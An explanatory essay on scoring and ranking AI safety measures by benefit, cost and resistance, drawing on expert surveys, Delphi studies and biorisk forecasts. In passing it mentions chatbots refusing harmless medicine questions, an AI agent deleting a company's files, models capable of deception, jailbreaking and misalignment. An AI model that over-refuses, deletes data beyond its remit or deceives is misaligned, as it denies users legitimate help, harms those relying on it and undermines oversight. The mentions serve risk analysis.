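# Ranking AI safety measures by benefit, cost and resistance to implementation

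## What it means to score and rank safety measures

Ranking AI safety measures means scoring each one on how much it would reduce risk, what it would cost and how strongly people would resist it, and then combining the scores into an order. A measure is any action meant to reduce risk from AI, such as a research programme on the inner workings of models, a company's rule that outsiders test its systems before release, or a law that makes developers report accidents. Those who need a ranking are mostly organisations with limited resources to allocate, such as a foundation with a budget, a ministry with staff and a few months of political support, or an AI company with engineers who could also work on its next product.

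*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, extracted 831 measures from just 13 documents. Its researchers sorted almost all of them into four categories and 23 subcategories but did not rank them. They also warned against treating how often a measure appears as a sign of its importance. Testing and auditing came up 127 times, while the documents rarely mentioned work on aligning models with human values, which the researchers regard as fundamental. Other catalogues also leave measures unranked. *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024) groups governance practices by stage of the AI lifecycle and lists them alphabetically within each group, so readers can find a practice but get no help choosing between them.

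MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025) offers a more selective list, based on interviews with 48 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office, several national AI safety institutes and other organisations. Interviewers asked them which interventions would make a substantial difference within two years if money were no limit and all the talent in the world were available. Their answers yielded 208 project proposals in eight domains, from technical alignment research to international coordination and crisis preparedness. The project began as preparation for a retreat of Halcyon Futures, a non-profit, where senior participants "stress-tested and prioritized" proposals. But MxSchons, who designed the method and led most of the interviews, does not report a ranking from the retreat when describing the project. The report went to the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving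 and other funders as a planning resource, although they have limited money and the interviewees were asked to assume no such limit.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks risks rather than safety measures. It is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Its 272 experts judged how severe various risks were and who should take responsibility for them. The researchers did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and proposed a separate Delphi study for that. Other surveys cover measures, but usually with shorter lists. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues took 27 measures from the literature and asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each would be effective.

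### The steps of a scoring scheme

Suppose a foundation can afford two projects out of four. Even listing the options involves choices. "Better security at AI companies" could be one entry or ten, and splitting it into ten gives it more chances to reach the top. Compiling the list is also error-prone. When the MIT researchers tried using AI assistants to extract measures from documents, the assistants missed some, merged others and occasionally made one up, so the team went back through the documents by hand.

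Next the foundation defines its criteria. Benefit is the hardest to define, because a measure reduces a particular harm by a particular date. To score it, raters need a threat model, which is an account of who or what causes the harm and by what steps. In one threat model, a small group uses AI to design a virus and releases it. Regular sequencing of the genetic material in wastewater could give early warning of that, but it would do nothing about a company chief whose AI workforce obeys nobody else. Many measures in the MIT collection came with no statement of the risk they address, and raters cannot sensibly score their benefit until someone supplies one.

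Raters also need to assume a timeline for when AI systems of a given capability will arrive. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens writes that researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years building up the field of AI policy and then advocate whatever they had come to agree on. He thinks AI that transforms society will probably come too soon for that. More policy research deserves a lower benefit score on his timeline than on a longer one.

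The most common scoring scale is 1 to 5, which is ordinal, meaning that its numbers give an order but not equal distances. If raters code "disagree" to "agree" as 1 to 5, the step from 4 to 5 may stand for a much bigger difference than the step from 2 to 3. The UK civil service's Government Analysis Function notes in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) that people give highly repeatable answers about the order of their preferences and less repeatable ones about their strength, yet weighted totals are valid only if the scores measure strength.

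The same guide divides rating into two jobs. Subject experts judge how well each option performs, using objective evidence where it exists, and decision-makers say how much each kind of performance matters to them. For the foundation, a security engineer can estimate how much harder a new safeguard would make it to steal a model, while the board decides how much it cares about theft compared with pandemics. One person may do both jobs, but a single number from that person then mixes a forecast with a preference. Raters also need to know what they are rating. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cites a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues on 50 safety practices, in which 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, probably because many of them didn't know what it was.

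The foundation can now combine the scores. The formula or procedure for this is the combining rule, and a very simple one subtracts cost and resistance from benefit. With invented scores, it gives this result:

| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Resistance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of new models | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wastewater monitoring for new viruses | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Planning for an international slowdown of AI | 5 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
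| Better security at AI companies | 4 | 5 | 2 | −3 |

The totals in the last column then determine the ranking. Slowdown planning has the highest benefit score but comes third because the raters gave it a 5 for resistance. The entry is loosely worded, so they may have been rating resistance to an actual slowdown, which many governments and companies would fight. Far fewer would fight a research group that drafts plans for one. If the raters had scored the planning alone and given it a 2 for resistance, its total would be 1 and it would move from third place to first, though its benefit score might also fall, since a plan reduces little risk until somebody uses it.

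The last step is to select a portfolio, the set of measures that the foundation pursues together, such as model testing plus wastewater monitoring. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to settle early on whether the options exclude one another, as rival sites for a hospital do, or whether the decision-maker can pick several, because portfolios raise extra questions. In AI safety, the decision-maker can nearly always pick several. Taking the top two rows is the right way to build the portfolio only if neither measure affects what the other achieves.

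### Where the method comes from

Methods for scoring and ranking options are older than AI safety and come from three sources. Governments use multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options when several objectives conflict and no common unit, such as money, covers them all. British officials had a manual for it by 2009, which the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero replaced in May 2024. Health researchers built their own version. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* reports that a panel of 15 experts met 12 times between 2005 and 2007, with World Bank support, to work out how the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative should set priorities for research spending. As *Ideometrics* (2025) describes the method, organisers fix the context and a few criteria, dozens of experts propose research ideas, the organisers merge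 duplicates, and all the experts then score every idea on how likely it is to meet each criterion. Researchers have since used it more than 100 times. The third source is charity evaluation, in which donors compare causes by the good that an extra dollar would do. Effective altruism, a movement built around such comparisons, popularised the criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness, and many people who fund or study AI safety came to the subject through it. *Which AI safety benchmark do we need most in 2025* (2024), for instance, ranks possible safety tests for AI by the harm they might prevent and acknowledges effective altruism as an inspiration.

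### Choosing without scores

Many people set priorities without scoring them. In July 2026, for example, the writer Benjamin Todd published a list of 11 unscored priorities in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. He started from points of agreement among the people he most respects in the field and looked for actions that help, or at least do no harm, according to many different views of the problem. He then asked which of these were most neglected relative to their upside, especially in the most dangerous scenarios.

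His first priority is research on aligning and controlling AI, to be done before AI speeds up its own development. The next six are independent testing and the tracking of computing power; red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch; preparation for an international slowdown; a balance of power between companies and between countries; security against the theft of models; and defences against engineered pandemics. The eighth, ninth and tenth are preparing for later questions, such as how to treat digital minds; preparing to use AI itself for all these tasks; and informing the public and training more people. He writes that "anyone who's confident what they're doing is helpful is wrong," and his eleventh priority is to improve the list.

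Todd uses all the criteria of a scoring scheme in his reasoning, but he applies them unevenly. He calls pandemic defence "unusually tractable". He says that a delay of one extra year would be far more feasible politically than an indefinite pause, which is a judgement about resistance. He supports the case for work on digital minds and similar questions by pointing out that only tens of people work on them worldwide. But he does not assess all 11 items on the same criteria, so a donor with money for one of them cannot tell from the list whether securing the labs should come before monitoring wastewater.

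The choice of filter matters more than the lack of scores. A search for actions that look good from many viewpoints will tend to pass over a measure that one group thinks essential and another thinks disastrous, however large its benefit. CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses a similar filter, choosing twenty policy options for Europe by how they perform across five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. Dickens, by contrast, describes a trade-off between weak advice that is easy to accept and strong advice that makes sense only to people with particular beliefs, and says he leans towards the strong kind. Of 34 areas, he reviewed two closely, advocacy on extinction risk from AI and the welfare of animals in a world with advanced AI, largely because others neglect them. He believes a moratorium on frontier AI development would be the best outcome for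 preventing extinction, although his top project ideas do not depend on it. Neither he nor Todd used scores, and both cared about neglectedness, but their lists are very different, mainly because they took opposite sides of that trade-off.

### The case for scores and the case against

The best reason to score safety measures is that it shows people where they disagree. Suppose one critic of an AI slowdown thinks it would delay medical advances, and another thinks governments would never agree to it. Dickens lists both objections. In an unscored debate, both critics simply oppose the slowdown, but on a score sheet the first gives it a high cost score and the second a high resistance score. New evidence about public opinion might change the second critic's mind but should not change the first's. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* makes a similar case for scoring in health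 research, arguing that scores from many experts let funders see each idea's strengths and weaknesses as well as its rank.

Scores also allow a decision-maker to test how much a ranking depends on an assumption. The British government's guide for officials, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), has a worked example with four options and four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent on the criteria, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. Officials should therefore discuss how much the second criterion matters, and can stop debating options B and D, which score much lower with both sets of weights.

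However, numbers may make guesses look like measurements. The treasury of the Australian Capital Territory prefers a mostly qualitative approach for this reason. Its *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach* warns that numerical scoring can give people too rosy a view of how accurate and rigorous the analysis is. Even the British guide, which favours the method, forbids what it calls simple scoring and weighting, and it allows the full method only for cutting a long list down to a short one. Officials must then use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The problem with the simple version, according to the Government Analysis Function, is that people score options against the name of a criterion with little shared idea of what it means. An email asking fifty researchers to rate a spreadsheet of measures from 1 to 5 would probably have this problem, and so would the imaginary foundation's table.

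A benefit score doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and this problem is more serious for AI than for roads or hospitals. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and the centralisation of power, which have no historical base rates to check estimates against. A score of 3 for alignment research rests almost wholly on opinion, whereas the same score for wastewater monitoring can draw on decades of epidemiology.

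Careful scoring also takes time. *Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan* (2025) used the child-health method and took 22 months from identifying the experts to analysing their answers. Afghanistan was a hard place to run a survey in those years, and an AI funder could surely move faster. Still, 22 months is nearly all of the two-year period the Peregrine interviewers asked about.

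Ranking measures without numbers still involves guesswork. Todd's judgement that a measure is neglected relative to its upside is as much an estimate as a score of 4 out of 5, and it is harder to challenge. The Australian guidelines suggest a compromise, in which ACT Treasury has project teams rate every option against every criterion, rank the options and justify the result in writing. For AI safety, the written reasons may be more useful than the ratings, because a funder can see from them which scores are supported by evidence.

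## Benefit: how much a measure would reduce risk

The imaginary foundation gave independent testing of new models a 4 for benefit without defining what the score measured. Its raters could have meant any of four quantities, and the choice of quantity can reverse a ranking.

### Four meanings of benefit

Relative risk reduction is the share of a risk that a measure removes. Absolute risk reduction is that share multiplied by the baseline risk, the probability of the harm if nobody takes further measures. Suppose measure A halves a 2% risk, to 1%, and measure B cuts a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%. A's relative reduction is five times as large as B's, but A removes only one percentage point of risk and B removes two. If the two harms are equally bad, B does twice as much good.

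Raters may also account for the chance that a measure will be adopted. Suppose safeguard A would reduce risk by 1 point and companies are 90% likely to adopt it, while treaty B would reduce risk by 2 points but has a 30% chance of adoption. Multiplying each reduction by its chance of adoption gives 0.9 points for A and 0.6 for B, so A ranks higher.

A funder may care more about marginal benefit, the extra risk reduction from the next unit of resources. If campaigners for A have nearly won, another $1 million might raise its chance of adoption only from 90% to 92%, an expected risk reduction of 0.02 points. If the same money would raise B's chance from 30% to 35%, the expected reduction is 0.1 points, five times as much.

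| Meaning of "benefit" | A: halves a 2% risk | B: cuts a 20% risk by a tenth | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | 50% | 10% | A |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1 point | 2 points | B |
| Weighted by chance of adoption | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | A |
| Marginal benefit of $1 million | 0.02 points | 0.1 points | B |

When comparing two measures, a donor with $1 million needs to know their marginal benefits, whereas a parliament that can impose either one needs to know their absolute benefits. If a scheme also scores resistance, raters should not weight benefit by the likelihood of adoption, because opposition to a treaty, for example, would then count against it twice. They should instead score benefit on the assumption that the measure is carried out.

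When comparing measures, raters need baseline risks only if the measures address different threats. If two measures both reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, the one that removes the larger share of that risk also removes more percentage points, whatever the baseline. To compare either one with a measure against cyberattacks, raters need a baseline for each threat, and baselines are often the least certain numbers in the ranking.

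### Asking experts whether they agree

Early surveys of experts on AI safety measures did not collect estimates of these quantities. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of 51 experts from "AGI labs", universities, non-profits and think tanks. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The experts rated their agreement with 50 statements about what these labs should do, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

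The 51 respondents agreed on average with each of the 50 statements. The mean score was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9. Outside audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, all scored 1.8. That 0.1 difference is equivalent to about five of the 51 people choosing "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree". Notifying other labs scored lowest, at 0.4.

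The survey was useful in 2023, when companies and regulators had no settled list of good practices. It showed broad support for a long list, including from people inside the companies, who agreed more strongly (1.54) than academics did (1.16). It is much weaker as a ranking of benefit. Schuett and colleagues asked what labs *should* do, so an expert who thought a practice effective but too expensive might have marked it down. The statement with the most disagreement (16.2%) was that labs should avoid sudden jumps in capability. The dissenters may have doubted that this would reduce risk or disliked what it would cost. The median respondent also finished the survey in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating.

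For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and a group made up of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and other serious threats to public health. They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

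Those assumptions rightly keep resistance out of the benefit score. They also rule out bad execution, which is harder to defend because poor execution reduces the benefit of some measures more than others. An audit by an unqualified auditor may be worse than none if it gives people false reassurance. Several participants objected that the value of the measures depended on large "ifs" of this kind.

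The researchers recommended eight measures, choosing them by the experts' agreement and by how often the measures appeared in the experts' lists of the ten that would work best in combination:

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, lowest to highest of the four risk areas |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
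| Third-party audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of how companies test | 63–83% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% |

Uuk and colleagues single out incident reporting, third-party audits and risk assessments as the top three measures, noting that each won more than 60% agreement in every risk area and appeared in more than 40% of the top-ten lists. Whistleblower protections and outside assessment of testing also meet both thresholds, so the difference between third and fifth place is small. How much support for a measure varies across risks is often more informative than its rank. Support for filtering varies by 33 points depending on the risk, so a single benefit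 score would hide most of what the experts think about it.

The top-ten question produced a somewhat different order. Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits, more than chose any other measure. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI did better in these lists than in the separate ratings, and access for vetted outside researchers did worse. Perhaps some measures are more or less valuable when combined with others. The researchers also suggest that the experts may have answered inconsistently because the survey was long and complicated.

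For every measure, at least 91% of the experts were counted as thinking it technically feasible because they left empty a box for saying that the science or technology was too immature. Identity checks on customers had the most doubters, at 9%, followed by "unlearning" techniques that remove harmful capabilities from a trained model, at 8%. These figures are little help in choosing between measures because they vary so little. They also don't cover political feasibility, since an expert who considered a measure politically hopeless had no reason to tick the box. The 24 experts who wrote comments on feasibility were more sceptical. Some doubted, for instance, that anyone can yet forecast a model's capabilities well enough to assess its risks before training it.

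Expert agreement is a poor basis for ranking measures because it reflects how many experts think a measure works, but not how much they expect it to reduce risk. Suppose all the experts on a panel believe that a staff hotline would cut some risk by 0.1 percentage points. Half of them believe that a strict licensing law would cut it by 4 points, and the other half think the law would do nothing. The hotline gets 100% agreement and the law gets 50%, but the panel's average estimate for the law is a 2-point reduction, 20 times that for the hotline. A ranking by agreement will therefore favour modest, familiar measures over larger and more disputed ones.

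The scale also has a ceiling, so an expert who strongly agrees with five measures cannot record that one of them would reduce risk ten times as much as the others. Experts can agree with all 27 measures, since supporting one doesn't require giving up another. Making them choose ten forces them to leave out 17, but their first and tenth choices still count the same.

### Forecasts for a bundle of measures

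In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from June 2026, 272 experts estimated how bad 24 risks could become by 2030, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

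With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations only five stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm each remained at 12%, while inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, remained at 11%. "Dangerous capabilities" here means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The study gives figures for both scenarios for several of the gravest risks:

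| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 |

Mitigations cut the same absolute amount of risk from dangerous capabilities as from competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states. That amount is more than half of the risk from racing but less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities.

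Each drop is an estimate for whatever package of policies the experts had in mind, so it can't be divided among individual measures. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages. One may have pictured outside audits and identity checks on customers, another liability laws and a treaty. The larger drops may mean that those risks are easier to reduce, but the MIT-led team also suggests that work on those risks may already be under way, or that higher starting numbers may have further to fall.

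The panel's estimate for the bundle can still be used to check other people's scores. A rater who thinks one ordinary measure would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by 15 points expects more from that measure than the panel expected from the whole bundle.

The definition of "catastrophic" also affects the ranking. The experts could classify a harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to roughly $100 billion. At that rate, the threshold for deaths is more than 80 times as severe as the threshold for financial losses.

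One measure might cut the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by three percentage points, while another cuts the chance of a pandemic with a million deaths by one. A funder who counts catastrophes averted would rate the cyber measure three times as high as the pandemic measure, but one who converts the losses into deaths at Righetti's rate would rate the pandemic measure about 28 times as high. The breadth of the definition may partly explain why environmental harm ends up level with weapons and cyberattacks in the mitigated scenario. The researchers suspect that some thresholds don't match, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

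The ranking of measures can depend on how much harm an event must do to be counted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters mostly expected the smaller events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon a less likely cause. A funder who ranks measures by the lower threshold will therefore tend to protect infrastructure and networks, while defences against engineered viruses would probably rank higher under the higher threshold.

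### Forecasts with and without a named measure

A better approach is to ask for the probability of a specific harm by a specific date, both with and without a specific measure in place. The difference between the two probabilities is the absolute risk reduction. Dividing that difference by the probability without the measure gives the relative risk reduction.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* to study whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help people cause epidemics. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline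 and 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two safeguards. The first is a rule that developers of the most advanced models must keep the models' weights (the numbers that make them work) private, together with protections against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into giving forbidden help. The second is a legal duty, in the major economies, for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

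The two safeguards together would therefore reduce annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Since the epidemic in question kills more than 100,000 people, this would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. A funder can compare that figure with the cost of the safeguards or with a forecast for a different threat, which is impossible with "87% of experts agreed".

But the 0.4% is for the two safeguards together. A funder who can afford only one needs a forecast for each alone as well as for the pair, because the safeguards may overlap. Everyone did know what was in this bundle, unlike in the Delphi study.

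The 0.85 points also apply only if AI has given half of non-experts this skill. If a funder thinks there is a 20% chance of that by 2028, the scenario adds 0.17 points to the safeguards' benefit, on top of any benefit in other scenarios. Estimating that chance is hard, and experts have misjudged the timing of AI capabilities before. The same participants considered an AI that matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% in that case. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

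Raters can also estimate risk with and without a measure by breaking the threat into steps, as Righetti does for epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people with the relevant background by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try and the chance that an attack takes off, and then factors in the number of deaths. Raters can ask which step a measure changes. DNA screening, for example, makes it harder to get the materials without being caught. Because the steps multiply, a measure that uniformly halves any one of them halves the whole risk.

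A measure's absolute benefit also depends on the baseline risk. Righetti estimates the annual chance of such an epidemic at 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack and nobody adds further safeguards. Even a measure known to halve this risk could therefore reduce it by anywhere from 0.075 to 6.5 percentage points. This uncertainty hardly affects a choice between two defences against lone attackers, but it matters a great deal to a funder choosing between biosecurity and, say, alignment research.

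Researchers have checked some of the steps in these forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had LLMs from mid-2025. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted what percentage of novices would complete all three core tasks. Their median forecast for the group with LLMs was 27%, but the true figure was 5.2%. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters did best, with 16%.

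Learning of the error barely changed the forecasts that matter most for a benefit score. After 65 of the forecasters saw the results, their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their answer. That may be reasonable, because newer models could help novices more than the mid-2025 models did, and an outbreak could start without any help from AI. But it also suggests that the forecasts depend on much that nobody has tested. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

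Events are unlikely to show how much the safeguards reduce risk. A risk of 1.25% a year means one such epidemic every 80 years on average, and a risk of 0.4% means one every 250. A 2028 without an epidemic would be consistent with both forecasts, so it wouldn't show whether the safeguards had reduced the risk by 0.85 percentage points or not at all. Trials can test parts of the process, such as whether screening catches suspicious orders, but estimating how many lives this would save will still require judgement.

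A forecast about one harm can also undervalue a measure with several uses. Protections against jailbreaking might prevent some cyberattacks and fraud as well as epidemics, while DNA screening does little outside biology. To compare the two fairly, a funder would need to forecast every harm that each might reduce and add up the results in a common unit, such as expected deaths.

The wording of the question can also mislead forecasters. Suppose they are asked how likely an epidemic is if the major economies have made DNA screening compulsory. One forecaster may reason that governments would only have done this after a near miss, and therefore that the risk is high, which would make screening look less useful than it is. Another may assume that governments able to agree on screening are competent in other ways, and so overestimate its benefit. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by asking what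 would happen if the law passed and everything else stayed the same.

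## Cost: what a measure uses up, and who pays

The imaginary foundation gave better security at AI companies a 5 for cost, the highest in its table. No foundation could buy that security itself, so the raters must have been thinking of what the companies would spend. They gave wastewater monitoring a 3, probably thinking of the foundation's own grant. The table subtracts both costs as if the same organization were paying them.

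### What a single cost score hides

Suppose an outside auditor charges $500,000 to test a new model, and the test delays its release by three weeks. If the model would earn its developer an extra $20 million a day, the delay costs $420 million, or 840 times the fee. A rater might score the audit 1 for cost when thinking only of the fee, but 4 when thinking of the delay.

Budgets also leave out the scarcity of staff. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since, but a project that needs ten of its most experienced researchers still takes them away from other work, whatever their salaries. The Peregrine interviews didn't account for this scarcity, because the interviewers asked people to assume that all the talent in the world was available.

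Computing power is scarce too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI company that must divide its chips between speeding up AI progress, researching safety and serving customers. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the danger, so the timing of the research matters as well as the amount. Using a thousand chips for safety research costs the company more when it is turning customers away than when it has idle chips.

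A measure may also make the AI perform worse, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax". Some treat it as avoidable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, assumes that extra spending on safety training won't make a model less useful, because the training already aims for the cheapest balance between safety and usefulness. A rater who shares that assumption will count only the price of the data and training, while one who has seen chatbots refuse harmless questions about medicines will also count lost performance.

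A safety measure can deprive the public of benefits that never appear in a company's accounts. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) suggests leaving enough slack in systems that use AI for people to notice misbehaviour before it spreads. But he acknowledges that some of the most valuable uses of AI depend on fast responses and tightly linked systems. If a person had to check every decision an AI made in running an electricity grid, the grid would be safer but would lose some of the benefit of using AI.

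Some measures do harm as a side effect. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some vaccine researchers, and raters should count that as a cost. But if a measure makes another catastrophe more likely, they should subtract that from its benefit, because benefit covers changes in risk. Raters should record each harm in only one column so that they don't count it twice. Likewise, they should count a company's anger at an expensive rule only under resistance.

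### The same measure, cheap and dear

Lost competitive position is a cost to a company, but much of it is not a cost to society. If a developer delays a model and its customers move to a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses. The developer's board will count the whole loss, but a government adding up costs for the country should count only what customers lose by using the second-best product, plus any business that goes abroad.

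Funders and developers can disagree just as widely. With invented figures:

| Measure | Cost to a foundation | Cost to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a law on model security | $1 million for lawyers and campaigners | $2 billion for secure data centres, and slower research |
| Free set of safety tests for any company to use | $20 million over three years | A few days of engineers' time |

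The campaign is the cheaper of the two for the foundation but by far the more expensive for the developer. Both rankings are correct, so a cost score has to specify who pays.

The ranking in the foundation's original table can change depending on whose costs are counted. Suppose the foundation counts only its own spending and gives a campaign for better security a 1 for cost instead of a 5. With a benefit of 4 and a resistance of 2, the total rises from −3 to 1, and security moves from last place to first. That may be the right ranking for a foundation that wants to know where its next dollar goes furthest, but it would be a poor guide for a legislature, which also has to consider the $2 billion. A foundation that cares about the public good should probably use its own cost to allocate its budget and society's cost to check that it isn't campaigning for something wasteful.

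Often nobody wants to pay for a safety measure because the benefits go to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds this problem in AI safety research, which has high initial costs and produces ideas that others can use. A company that spends $50 million on a better way to detect deception in models bears the whole cost, but its rivals can use the method once it is published. The article therefore regards public grants as essential, but it also suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance. If they had to buy it from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would in effect be joining a shared research venture. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the economist Charles Jones has suggested funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI. The research would cost the same under all three schemes, but taxpayers would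 pay for it through grants, AI companies through insurance, and chip buyers through the GPU tax.

The cost of a measure can also fall on different companies in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a company that provides a language model and other firms that build products on it, all of which can pay for safety training. If the provider trains its model to refuse to help with fraud, a hundred firms using it may not have to. A cost score for safety training is therefore incomplete unless it counts both what the provider spends and what the firms save.

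### Acting alone and acting together

The cost of a measure to the same company can vary with what its rivals do. A company that slows its research alone loses customers and staff to faster companies. If they all slow down by the same amount, they keep their relative positions, and the cost is mostly the delay in getting better AI.

Suppose there are two such companies. Slowing down costs a company 5 units if its rival keeps racing and 1 unit if the rival slows too. Each company that slows makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 units to both of them. A company that races while the other slows also picks up 4 units of extra business. One company's results are then:

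| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Company races** | 0 | 6 |
| **Company slows** | −3 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by racing. But each would get 3 units if both slowed, and none if both raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the term Jones uses when he describes the AI companies to Gilson. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, concludes from a simplified model that the incentives will keep favouring speed until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

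Some measures are worth taking even if nobody else takes them. A company can let its staff raise concerns, test its models for dangerous abilities and publish most of its safety research without falling far behind. But if a careful company alone adopts a safeguard that halves the speed of its research, a less careful one may take the lead, and the total risk could rise. That safeguard may still be well worth adopting under a treaty or law that binds everyone.

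A score sheet therefore needs two cost columns for such measures, one for acting alone and one for acting together. In the example, slowing down would score 5 in one and 1 in the other, and an average of 3 would describe neither situation. A company can also promise to take a costly step once its main rivals do, which commits it only to the lower cost. But the promise reduces no risk until the rivals agree, so its benefit score should be low until then.

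Jackson gives a reason to think that acting alone is sometimes cheaper than it looks. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and argues that companies and countries will compete on what is left of AI's benefits after they have paid for the accidents. A firm that adopts AI later but manages it better could overtake one that adopted it first. This argument is persuasive for measures that protect the firm that pays for them, such as backups that let it keep working when an AI agent deletes its files. It applies much less to measures that mainly protect strangers, such as safeguards against designing a virus. Organisations also may not bother to protect themselves if they know that somebody else's failure can hurt them anyway, according to an earlier study of infrastructure by Auerswald and colleagues, which Jackson quotes.

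### Break-even analysis

Forecasts of how much a measure would reduce risk are often too uncertain to compare with its cost. Break-even analysis instead calculates how much the measure would have to reduce risk to be worth its cost, by dividing the cost by the value of avoiding the harm.

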